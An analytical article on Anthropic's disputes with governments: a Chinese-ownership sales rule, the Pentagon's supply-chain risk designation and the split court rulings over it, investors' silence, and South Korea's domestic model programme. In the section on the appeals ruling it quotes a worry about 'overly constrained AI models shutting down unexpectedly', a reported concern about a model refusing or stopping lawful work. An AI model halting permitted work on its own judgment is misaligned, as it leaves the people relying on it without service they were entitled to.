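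Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The firm can't buy Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. If the Chinese company owned 40%, the firm would pass the 50% test, although Anthropic could still refuse to serve the firm if other arrangements gave the Chinese owner control.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the security services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve rival models. The rule was expected to cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. It also cost Anthropic's cloud partners some sales, and there is no sign that any of them tried to stop the rule.

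An ownership test is easy to apply, but it misses other kinds of connection. SK Telecom passes easily because its largest shareholder is its Korean parent, with about 30%. American officials' concerns about the company in June were not about a Chinese majority owner.

### Why the Department of War called Anthropic a risk

Anthropic's most serious dispute with a government was about how that government, as a customer, could use Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. The terms of use always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, accepted those terms at first. It gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months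 of checks and awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200m in July 2025.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

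On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the government.

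Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

The lost $200m contract was worth roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026), but it covered two years, so the yearly effect was probably about half that. The label could do much more damage. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that, by its own estimate, the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

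### Investors that also sell to the Pentagon

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, and in 2022 the department chose them, along with Oracle, to share cloud contracts worth up to $9bn. Taken literally, Hegseth's order on commercial activity would have made the three investors choose between military work and doing business with Anthropic, including renting it computers, selling Claude and buying more shares.

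Legal scholars doubted from the start that he could do this. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), they thought the department could stop contractors from using Claude in its work but not from investing in Anthropic. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the wider ban "flatly illegal".

The government later conceded in court that no law supported the ban, but never withdrew it. The court pointed out that the department could enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to other companies. Amazon or Google might therefore have had reason to be careful even if their lawyers were sure the order was invalid.

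Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when its dispute with the Pentagon came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, which cites two people briefed on the meeting. One investor told Semafor that speaking up might make things worse. Jassy also met Amodei around that time, and two investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other shareholders to look for a way to end the dispute.

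Some companies preferred to speak through a trade group. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote in a letter that it was concerned about the use of a supply-chain label in "a procurement dispute". Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) notes that the letter did not name Anthropic. The council and three other trade groups then filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

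Jassy's silence suggests that a lab can't count on a large investor to defend its safety policy to an important customer. It is weak evidence that Amazon disagreed with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance, because Amazon had a lot to lose whichever side it took. The investors who wanted a compromise didn't get one, since Anthropic kept both restrictions.

### The August ruling and the September defeat

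Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. The results were opposite.

| | Section 3252, on military purchasing | The 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives |
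| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| What came next | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Hegseth had acted without giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the department had shown no sign of considering milder steps. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

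The ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, but left the department free to choose another AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

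The 2018 law gave the government a broader definition to rely on. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case, weighing the military's needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". In September, a majority of the court upheld the designation. Anthropic had shown that it could not switch off or change a model the military was already running. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

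The majority's point about new versions is true of every AI company. In the San Francisco case the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. If being able to train limits into a model is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the law could cover any lab that refuses a use the department wants. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

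The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The two courts considered much the same events, so the dispute over motive remains open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The case was still pending in mid-November.

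As long as both rulings stand, the department and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems, but contractors can otherwise do business with Anthropic and own its shares. Amazon can keep its stake and its computing contract, but it can't build Claude into what it sells to the military.

The designation also made it harder for the government to keep access to suppliers. In April, while the department was trying to remove Claude, the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Mythos, and White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on the model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Losing access to Mythos, one of the strongest models for finding software flaws, is also a risk, and officials elsewhere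 in the government seem to have taken it seriously.

### South Korea's programme for its own models

Governments that depend on American labs worry instead that the US government could cut off their access. South Korea's science ministry is paying for an alternative. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build large AI models in the country, led by SK Telecom, LG, Naver, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, part of a games company. The ministry provides support such as computing power and data, and wants the models to perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones. It planned to review the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

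SK Telecom's team built A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team passed the first review in January 2026, as did LG and Upstage. The ministry dropped Naver and NC AI. Naver had used an image-reading component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry decided this broke its independence rule.

That decision bears on whether a stake in a foreign lab could make a company ineligible. Three of the five original teams had money in Anthropic: SK Telecom directly, LG through its venture arm and Naver through an outside fund. There is no public sign that the ministry treated any of these holdings as a conflict of interest or a bar to taking part. It looked at where the parts of each model came from, and Naver lost its place over borrowed software.

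The test suits the programme's purpose. If SK Telecom trained A.X K1 itself, South Korea can keep using it whatever happens to Anthropic, even though SK Telecom owns 0.3% of Anthropic. The stake also gives SK Telecom very little reason to hold A.X back. It would be a more serious problem if SK Telecom had used Claude to produce A.X's training data, because the Korean model would then depend partly on an American one, but there is no public evidence that it did.

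SK Telecom hopes to attract Anthropic to its planned Korean data centre, which creates a bigger conflict of interest than its shares in Anthropic do. If chips or electricity ran short, it might have to choose between a foreign customer that pays well and its own model. The ministry could require teams to reserve enough computing power for their domestic models.

The ministry has not chosen between the two approaches. It signed its cooperation agreement with Anthropic in June 2026, the same month that SK Telecom lost access to Mythos and everyone lost access to Fable. A.X K1 may be weaker than either model, but the US government can't withdraw it from Korean users as easily.
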